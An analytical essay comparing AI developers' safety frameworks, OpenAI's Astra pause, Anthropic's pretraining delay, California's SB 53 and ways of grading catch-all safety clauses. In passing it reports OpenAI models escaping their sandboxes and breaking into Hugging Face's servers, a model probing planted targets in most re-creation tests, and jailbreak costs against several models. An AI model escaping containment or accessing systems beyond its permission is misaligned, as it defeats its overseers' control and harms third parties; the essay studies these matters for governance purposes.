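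The phrase "large-scale internal deployment" is another difficulty because it refers to use by OpenAI's own staff, while the complaint was about a release to customers. To prove a breach of the framework as written, a critic might need to know how widely OpenAI was using GPT-5.3-Codex internally, which outsiders cannot see.

When Nolan asked in February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether anyone with the power to settle the dispute was looking into it.

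A specific clause also failed to settle what the developer had to do. But it confined the argument to two fairly narrow questions: whether the safeguards depend on autonomy, and whether this model had it. The critics could point to a particular model and a particular line of text, and OpenAI had to answer. Its answer also commits it to applying the safeguards if a later model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. If the framework had contained only the invented clause, OpenAI could have replied that it did not believe the risk was unacceptable, and the critics would have had little to argue about.

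The ambiguity was also avoidable, because a reviewer who tried to turn that row of the table into yes-or-no controls would probably have asked whether autonomy was a condition. Contract law gives drafters a reason to be this careful, since courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. It is unknown whether a California court would treat a safety framework the same way. If courts instead deferred to any plausible reading by the developer, an ambiguous safeguard would benefit the company more than a clear one. The disputed safeguards matter because they are meant for models that get around their sandboxes, as OpenAI's models did five months later when they broke into Hugging Face.

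### The pause on Astra

OpenAI next faced a higher threshold. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened its security requirements and paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

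Under OpenAI's framework, when a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI halted only some of the work, but it had a defence, because it had decided only that Astra might meet the threshold, not that it did. The duty to halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which it could do by writing a document. It would need more than a document to continue, though, because elsewhere in the framework it promises to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

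On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI was disclosing both to the software's maintainers, so at least a few people outside the company would be able to confirm they were real.

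The safeguards are harder to judge from outside. On tests in which someone tries to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further layers of protection back up these refusals. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach and planted tempting targets nearby. Sol tried to reach them in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what failure rate would have been low enough. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model two days later, 27 days after the first public warning. At first, only a small group of testers had access for advanced cybersecurity work.

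OpenAI said that slowing down involved "great cost and delays to frontier research" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

The threshold wasn't the only reason OpenAI slowed down. The company had also paused some of its most advanced training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach to make its training systems more secure. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, restarting one on 28 August, and was still delaying some smaller experiments in September. OpenAI had just broken into Hugging Face's servers and might well have slowed down without any threshold. At most, the Astra case shows that OpenAI did not ignore an inconvenient trigger when it was already under pressure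 to be careful.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Anthropic's delay is easy to misdescribe because Amodei announced several in the same essay. The main one, in a passage StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), was to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

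ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly described a delay to training. Johnson, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), wrote instead that the six-week delay applied to the public release of a model. The passages Johnson quotes show that these were separate decisions. Anthropic had paused general releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited how widely its own staff could use one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

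No clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appears to have required the pretraining delay. The company had recently announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, but its promises to delay apply only if it also has a clear lead or its competitors are all careful. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests he did not think Anthropic had a significant lead. The remaining provision was the promise to "strongly consider" a pause, which Anthropic could have kept without delaying anything.

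The condition for ending the delay is just as open-ended. Amodei said Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company therefore has to be satisfied before it continues, but he gave no test result or security standard that would satisfy it. The people who want the model will also decide whether the safety and security progress is sufficient.

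A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter answered that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That is plausible if Anthropic secretly began pretraining in November, because many people would know. The answer is less reassuring if the company did wait but had never planned to start sooner, because Anthropic had not published the date when it would otherwise have started.

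Some of what Anthropic did around the same time is easier to check. Nolan reported in November that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Former colleagues and competitors would notice if this were untrue. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who according to Johnson come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, might also be able to see and report when pretraining starts, if Anthropic lets them.

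Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. An evaluator with access to the records could check a wait of any length by comparing two dates. Anthropic could have announced its pretraining delay in the same form by publishing the planned start date and the security standard it wanted to reach first.

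### The two decisions compared

| Question | OpenAI and Astra | Anthropic and its next model |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company hold back? | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Pretraining, for at least six weeks |
| What prompted the decision? | Test results close to a published threshold | A wish for better security and alignment |
| Did its framework require a halt? | Yes, once Astra reached Critical, until OpenAI had specified safeguards | No |
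| What allows work to continue? | OpenAI's judgement that safeguards are sufficient | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| What can outsiders check? | The threshold, the published test results and the release date | The announcement and, to some extent, the staff moves |
| What can they not check? | Exactly which work stopped, and whether the safeguards are good enough | The original schedule, the start of pretraining and the standard for resuming |

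The threshold made the biggest difference at the beginning. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical before Astra existed, so when Astra produced strong test results, the company had to decide whether it met that definition. Anthropic chose when and why to delay. By the end, the companies were in much the same position, because each could resume when its own leaders thought it had done enough.

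The company with no applicable duty also held back, and possibly gave up more, but this is weak evidence that wording matters little, because outsiders hear mainly about the delays that companies choose to announce. If Anthropic's leaders had considered a delay in October and rejected it, nobody outside would know, and the policy would not have required them to say so. If OpenAI had released Astra without any new safeguards, its own published test results would have been evidence against it. It could have concealed the results, but more people would have had to take part in the deception.

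Neither company had to persuade anyone else before it resumed. Amodei would apparently accept a change to this. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is warranted. Someone other than the developer would then interpret an open standard, as with the general duty clause. Amodei also writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time, but until it does, it can drop them without breaking a promise.

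### What Senate Bill 53 makes binding

California already enforces some promises of this kind. Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework if their annual revenue is $500 million or more. Each developer largely decides how demanding its framework will be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, noted that the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the resulting floor was low, since developers must adopt a plan but can choose which one and change it as needed, as long as they are honest about it and don't violate it.

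The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, their management of that risk, or their compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, OpenAI could argue that it honestly and reasonably believed it had complied, which might excuse its claim of compliance. But if the framework did require the misalignment safeguards, the exemption would not excuse OpenAI for leaving them out, so a court would still have to decide what the table means.

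The ban on misleading statements also covers claims about some actions that no framework requires. If Anthropic had secretly started pretraining in November, it would have broken no clause of its policy, but its announcement of a delay would have been false. Arguably, that would have been a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and if so, the state could pursue it. The ban protects the public much better against an invented delay than against a real one that made no difference to the schedule.

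Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so a watchdog group can complain but cannot sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The attorney general may also have trouble getting evidence. The committee proposed annual audits of whether developers had followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them. Other provisions in the July draft help an investigator more. Developers must describe and justify any redactions in published documents and keep the full text for five years, and they may not punish employees who report violations to the attorney general.

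### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking promises gives them a reason to make fewer promises, and perhaps vaguer ones.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that it will break a promise. The state could prove the breach 80% of the time if the promise is precise, but only 10% of the time if it is vague. If the penalty is *F*, the expected penalty for the precise promise is 0.05 × 0.8 × *F*, or 0.04*F*. That is eight times the expected penalty for the vague promise, which is 0.005*F*, and a company that makes no promise faces no penalty.

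At California's maximum penalty of $1 million, however, vague wording saves only $35,000, and no leading developer would rewrite its safety policy for that. Such a small penalty also gives a developer little reason to keep an expensive promise, since delaying a major release by a week could easily cost far more. The incentive to use vague wording becomes serious if a proven violation also loses the developer customers, investors or government contracts. If the total loss were $1 billion, vague wording would save $35 million.

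The calculation depends on a vague promise being safe, which a careful lawyer might doubt. After a disaster, a court could decide in hindsight that almost any risk had been "unacceptable", so a firm catch-all clause exposes the company to claims it cannot predict. With a narrow trigger, the lawyer can at least see where the liability ends. The safest wording for the company is "may consider", which sounds responsible but does not commit it to anything. Senate Bill 53 therefore probably discourages firm catch-all clauses more than it discourages listed triggers.

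The law limits this retreat. Developers cannot publish an empty framework, because they must describe their approach to certain required subjects. The committee's amendments added capability thresholds to these subjects, and the final law also covers them. A company can set its thresholds high, but it cannot easily omit listed triggers. The law does not, however, require it to include a catch-all duty.

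A developer that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new text within 30 days and justify the change. Critics can then see whether the framework has been weakened and challenge the reasons given. The ban on misleading statements makes it risky for a chief executive to advertise a firmer commitment than the framework contains. Companies that have signed the EU Code of Practice have a further reason not to weaken a framework written for California, because doing so does not release them from the Code's general duty.

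Some companies may want stricter rules. OpenAI lobbied against Senate Bill 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to go further, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, by requiring companies to monitor for serious incidents while they train and evaluate models and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had just adopted such measures itself, so a legal duty would put a similar burden on its rivals. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could protect established companies from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. Competition usually gives a company a reason to promise less than its rivals, but a duty that applies to all of them removes much of that reason.

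### Whether companies have begun to promise less

The most suggestive evidence is that Anthropic dropped its pause language in February 2026, less than two months after Senate Bill 53 took effect, as a company worried about penalties might have done. But Anthropic and Karnofsky both gave competition as the reason, and the company had begun to loosen its policy in October 2024, before the bill existed. The law may have added to existing pressure, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

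Anthropic's use of separate compliance documents for statutory duties could matter more in the long run. If those documents legally count as the company's framework, breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy is not in itself a violation of Senate Bill 53. The company could keep ambitious language in the policy and legally safe language in the compliance documents. That would at least remove the pressure to weaken the policy, though readers might wrongly assume that the state enforces both.

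The evidence that legal risk shaped OpenAI's wording is mixed. Its explanation of the GPT-5.3-Codex clause narrowed a duty, or at least confirmed the narrower reading, about a month after OpenAI could first face a penalty for breaking its framework. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous table in April 2025, before the bill became law, so fear of this law is unlikely to explain the ambiguity. It was also still applying the 2025 text when it released Astra. If OpenAI had been very anxious about the wording, it would presumably have replaced it sooner and been less likely to ask California for more duties.

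Researchers could look for the effect by comparing wording changes at companies above and below the $500 million revenue threshold. If the covered companies switched from "will" to "may" faster than the others, the law would be a likely cause. The comparison would be rough, because nearly all the leading American developers are above the threshold and smaller companies differ from them in many other ways.

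The next edition of OpenAI's framework should be more informative, because the company will write it knowing that the attorney general can enforce it and that critics will read its tables closely. If OpenAI moves the autonomy condition into the safeguards column, it will be promising less than the Midas Project thought it had promised, but an outsider could check whether it kept that promise.

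## Whether one framework can score highly on both

A company doesn't always have to choose between verifiability and robustness. Broad clauses are harder to check, but a framework can contain precise clauses as well. But if OpenAI's next framework promises less in clearer words, it will be more verifiable and probably less robust, and a grader will have to decide whether it has improved.

### One clause and the whole framework

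Deadlines, signed decisions and outside reviewers can make a catch-all clause easier to check, though never as easy as a precise threshold. But adding the clause doesn't change the wording of the others, so an auditor who could check nine capability thresholds can still check them after the company adds a vaguer tenth promise. The beta version of OpenAI's framework partly combined the two approaches. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged in that version that its risk categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to find new ones. The 2025 version scored zero on commitments to look for unknown risks before release.

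The clauses stop being independent if the company can use the general one to relax a listed one. Suppose a model crosses a threshold, and executives delay the safeguards because they judge the total risk acceptable. The threshold is as clear as before, but an auditor now also has to assess that judgment. Companies can find similar leeway without a catch-all clause, as Anthropic did when it decided that Claude Mythos Preview met the literal wording of a weapons threshold but not its purpose. A drafter can still remove the most obvious excuse with one sentence stating that the general duty adds to the listed duties and never replaces them.

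### Averages, minimums and weights

Suppose a framework has nine precise duties and one catch-all. A grader scores each duty by the share of cases in which an outsider with a stated level of access could establish whether the duty applied and whether the company met it. The precise duties score 0.8 each and the catch-all scores 0.2. All numbers in this calculation and the next are illustrative.

If nine duties score 0.8 and the catch-all scores 0.2, the plain average is a respectable (9 × 0.8 + 0.2)/10, or 0.74, but the minimum is a very low 0.2. A grader could also weight each duty by how much severe risk it covers. If the catch-all carries 30% of that risk, the weighted score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62.

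An average is easy to calculate, doesn't require anyone to guess where the danger lies, and rises whenever the company makes a duty clearer. But it also depends on how the drafter divides up the text. If the company splits each precise duty into two, the average rises from 0.74 to 0.77, although the company has promised nothing new.

Using the minimum score makes sense when someone can choose the weakest point. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, applies this reasoning to models. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. An attacker can choose the model that is cheapest to break, so the stronger safeguards on the others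 give the public limited protection.

An executive who wants to release a dangerous model has less choice, because if the model crosses a biology threshold, the biology duty applies however vague the catch-all is. The minimum score is therefore too harsh a summary of a whole framework, and it would be the same 0.2 for a framework whose other nine duties scored only 0.3. It is still worth reporting because it shows how bad the weakest promise is.

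Weighting by risk comes closest to showing what the public wants to know, which is how much of the danger an outsider can monitor, but nobody knows how much of the risk is unlisted. If the catch-all covers 10% of severe risk, the score is 0.74, the same as the plain average. If it covers 50%, the score is 0.50. A grader should publish that range instead of a single figure.

The methods also differ in what happens when the company deletes the catch-all:

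| Method | With the catch-all | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Weighted by risk, with uncovered risk scored as zero | 0.62 | 0.56 |

A company graded on its average or its minimum could improve its score by promising less. The weighted method removes that incentive only if the grader gives a zero for risk that no duty covers. The weighted figure then combines coverage with verifiability, because an outsider can be quite sure that a company with no duty has broken none, yet the company still scores zero. A grader who reports the figure should therefore call it something like "checkable coverage" and shouldn't add it to a separate grade for robustness.

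A framework can therefore score well on both qualities under the average method, but under the minimum method it can do so only if the catch-all becomes easier to check. Under the weighted method, with 30% of risk unlisted, the company would have to raise the catch-all's score from 0.2 to 0.6 to reach 0.74. To reach 0.8, it would have to make the catch-all as easy to check as the thresholds.

### How much protection a catch-all adds

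A verifiable promise is useful mainly if the company keeps it. Let *u* be the share of severe risk that no listed duty covers, *k* the share of the time that the company keeps its listed duties, and *c* the share of the time that it keeps the catch-all. If keeping a duty removes the risk that the duty covers, the framework removes this share of severe risk:

(1 − *u*)*k* + *uc*

Suppose 30% of severe risk is unlisted and the company keeps its listed duties 80% of the time. The list alone then covers 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of severe risk. If the company also keeps a catch-all 30% of the time, that adds 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, for a total of 65%. If it keeps the catch-all 60% of the time, the total is 74%.

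So even a catch-all that the company usually breaks can help, as long as it doesn't weaken the rest of the framework. It could do that if the company used it as an excuse to override listed duties, or if it took up staff time that would otherwise go into testing. The catch-all stops helping once compliance with the listed duties falls by *uc*/(1 − *u*). For a catch-all kept 30% of the time, that is 0.09/0.7, or about 13 percentage points, so compliance would have to fall from 80% to about 67%.

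The result is very sensitive to how much risk the list misses:

| Unlisted share of severe risk | List alone | With a catch-all kept 30% of the time | With a catch-all kept 60% of the time | Fall in listed compliance that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 3 points at 30%, 7 points at 60% |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 13 points at 30%, 26 points at 60% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 30 points at 30%, 60 points at 60% |

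Someone who thinks the list is nearly complete can reasonably worry that a loosely worded catch-all will do more harm than good, but someone who thinks the list misses half the danger should accept quite a lot of harm from such a clause. Much of the disagreement between supporters of precise triggers and supporters of general duties is about how much of the danger the list misses, and there are far too few known incidents to estimate that.

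The calculation so far overstates the benefit of a catch-all, because it assumes that a company without one ignores every unlisted danger. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to. The benefit of a catch-all should include only the decisions it changes. Suppose a company would act on 20% of unlisted dangers anyway. The list and the company's own judgement then cover 0.62 without a catch-all, and a catch-all that raises the 20% to 30% adds only 0.03. A fall of about four points in listed compliance would cancel that gain.

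Verifiability probably affects *c*, though it isn't in the formula, because a company has more reason to keep a promise when outsiders can tell whether it has. Supporters of precise triggers would say that a vague promise makes *c* barely higher than it would be without the promise. If they are right, a catch-all adds almost nothing unless outsiders can check it. The formula also leaves out the downside of false alarms, such as a long pause over a harmless model.

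### The twelve-framework assessment

The most detailed evidence on real frameworks is the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each company from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

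Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. No company reached 50% in any dimension. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would do, to judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. They concluded that the frameworks were better suited to helping companies develop their own practices than to holding them to account.

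A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This combined framework would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risks, perhaps because companies can copy audit committees from banking but nobody has yet worked out how to set a risk limit for AI. The combined framework is hypothetical, and one company's practices might not work at another.

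None of the 65 criteria covers a catch-all duty. The closest are two groups of criteria on searching for unknown risks before and after release. Four other criteria bear directly on whether outsiders can check a company: numerical thresholds, openness about test results, internal audit and external audit. The table gives the scores for unknown risks and the average of those four.

| Company | Unknown risks before release | New risks after release | Average of four checkable practices |
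|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% | 51% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 35% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 37% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 34% |
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 24% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% | 11% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 17% |

The average of the two scores for unknown risks has almost no linear relationship with the score for checkable practices (the correlation is about −0.09). Meta has by far the strongest commitment to find new dangers after release, through regular threat-modelling exercises, but one of the weakest records on checkable practices. Anthropic shows the reverse pattern. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, does comparatively well on both, partly because it promises an annual external audit. But SaferAI, which carried out the assessment,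 had helped to write G42's framework.

Twelve cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. Leaving out Meta alone changes the correlation from −0.09 to 0.32. The standard 95% confidence interval for the full set runs from about −0.63 to 0.51, so the two qualities could have a fairly strong correlation in either direction. Most of the scores for unknown risks are also so close to zero that there is little variation to explain.

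A company that assigns more lawyers and researchers to its framework can improve it in every respect, which would raise both scores even if the two qualities competed for the same staff. The average for checkable practices does rise with the overall score, with a correlation of 0.79, though partly because those practices count towards the overall score. The lack of a positive correlation between the two qualities doesn't show that they conflict, and since extra staff could have produced one, finding it wouldn't have shown that they are easy to combine.

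A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion would average about 37% on unknown risks and 61% on the checkable practices, higher than any of the twelve frameworks scored on either. A company could promise both Meta's search for new dangers and G42's external audit without any obvious contradiction. The combined framework would still score only 10% on finding dangers before release, because none of the twelve scored higher.

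### Newer ratings

These scores are already out of date for some companies. Anthropic's policy scored highest, but the assessment covered version 2.2, which has since been revised.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent rating, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. It covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. xAI got a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

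These grades don't show whether robustness and verifiability conflict. Experts from a panel of seven each gave a company one grade for its whole approach to safety frameworks, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. One reviewer could have marked Anthropic down for its vague wording and another for its missing pause commitment, but readers can't tell that from its B−. The grades also reflect more than the text of a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published one, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. The index is not fully independent of the earlier assessment, because it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though the panel did its own grading.

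The recommendations are more useful than the grades. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse its retreat from pausing and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It evidently does not think a company has to give up firm commitments to get measurable ones.

Any grade can also go out of date without readers noticing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of it. Companies didn't mention 30% of the material changes, and 64% were either unmentioned or described too vaguely for readers to learn what had happened. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to identify those clearly than changes that strengthened one.

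A model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and the reliability checks also relied on models, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. Even when a threshold is precise, readers can compare two versions of it only if they have both, and Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file under the same address or version label. Anthropic does better than most because, since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has published a marked-up copy showing the changes in every revision.

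### How to grade a catch-all clause

A grader who assesses a catch-all clause with GovAI's seven criteria can easily penalize the same fault several times. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word, the grader might mark the clause down for being unclear, hard to audit, easy to break, and not credible.

Something similar can happen in detailed scoring. When xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores on three criteria. Each reduction was defensible because the criteria cover different things, but a reader who treated the total as a count of separate problems would overestimate their number.

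Before using the criteria, the grader should check that the clause imposes a duty. Anthropic's current statement that it "would strongly consider" a pause does not. If the clause does impose a duty, the grader can ask a separate question under each criterion, assuming satisfactory answers to the others. The table applies this method to the commitment that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026.

| Criterion | Question about the clause | Anthropic's withdrawn commitment |
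|---|---|---|
| Credibility | If the company obeyed, would the required action contain the risk? | Strong, because it ruled out training and deployment without adequate safeguards |
| Robustness | Does it cover dangers that the triggers miss, and does anyone have to look for them? | Broad coverage, but no commitment to search |
| Feasibility | Could the company afford to obey? | Doubtful, since Karnofsky thought some safeguards might require a pause of years |
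| Compliance | What would make the company obey when that was expensive? | Weak, because competition gave it a strong reason not to |
| Empowerment | Does a named person have the authority and resources to act? | Fairly good, because the Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions |
| Transparency | Would two outsiders understand it in the same way? | Weak, because "acceptable" had no definition |
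| External scrutiny | Could an outsider examine the evidence and publish a judgement? | Limited, because the regular outside review covered only procedure |

Under this approach, the company loses marks only for transparency when it leaves "acceptable" undefined. When grading external scrutiny, the grader supposes that the word has a clear meaning and asks whether an outsider could see enough to apply it. An undefined term and too little outside access are different faults. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument and also decides what a good argument is. A precise definition would help, but Anthropic would still judge whether its own argument met it.

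Verifiability depends largely on transparency and external scrutiny, which are already graded, so the grader should not add it as an eighth grade. The grader can report it separately and state the level of access assumed, because the same catch-all might score 0.1 for the public and 0.5 for an outside auditor with the deep, secure access to non-public information that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes.

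The grader should then grade the whole framework twice, with the catch-all and without it, so that readers can see how the clause changes the grades. It might raise robustness from a D to a C, for example, but lower transparency from a B to a B−. The comparison also shows how the catch-all affects other clauses. If the company could use it to excuse itself from a threshold, that threshold should get lower grades in the version with the catch-all.

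Two graders should do this separately, keep their own copy of the text, and publish their disagreements along with the text's date and exact version. If their combined result improves when they delete the catch-all, they should be able to name the listed duty that the clause was undermining. If they can't, they have probably penalised the company for making a promise that is hard to check, while not penalising a company that made no promise.
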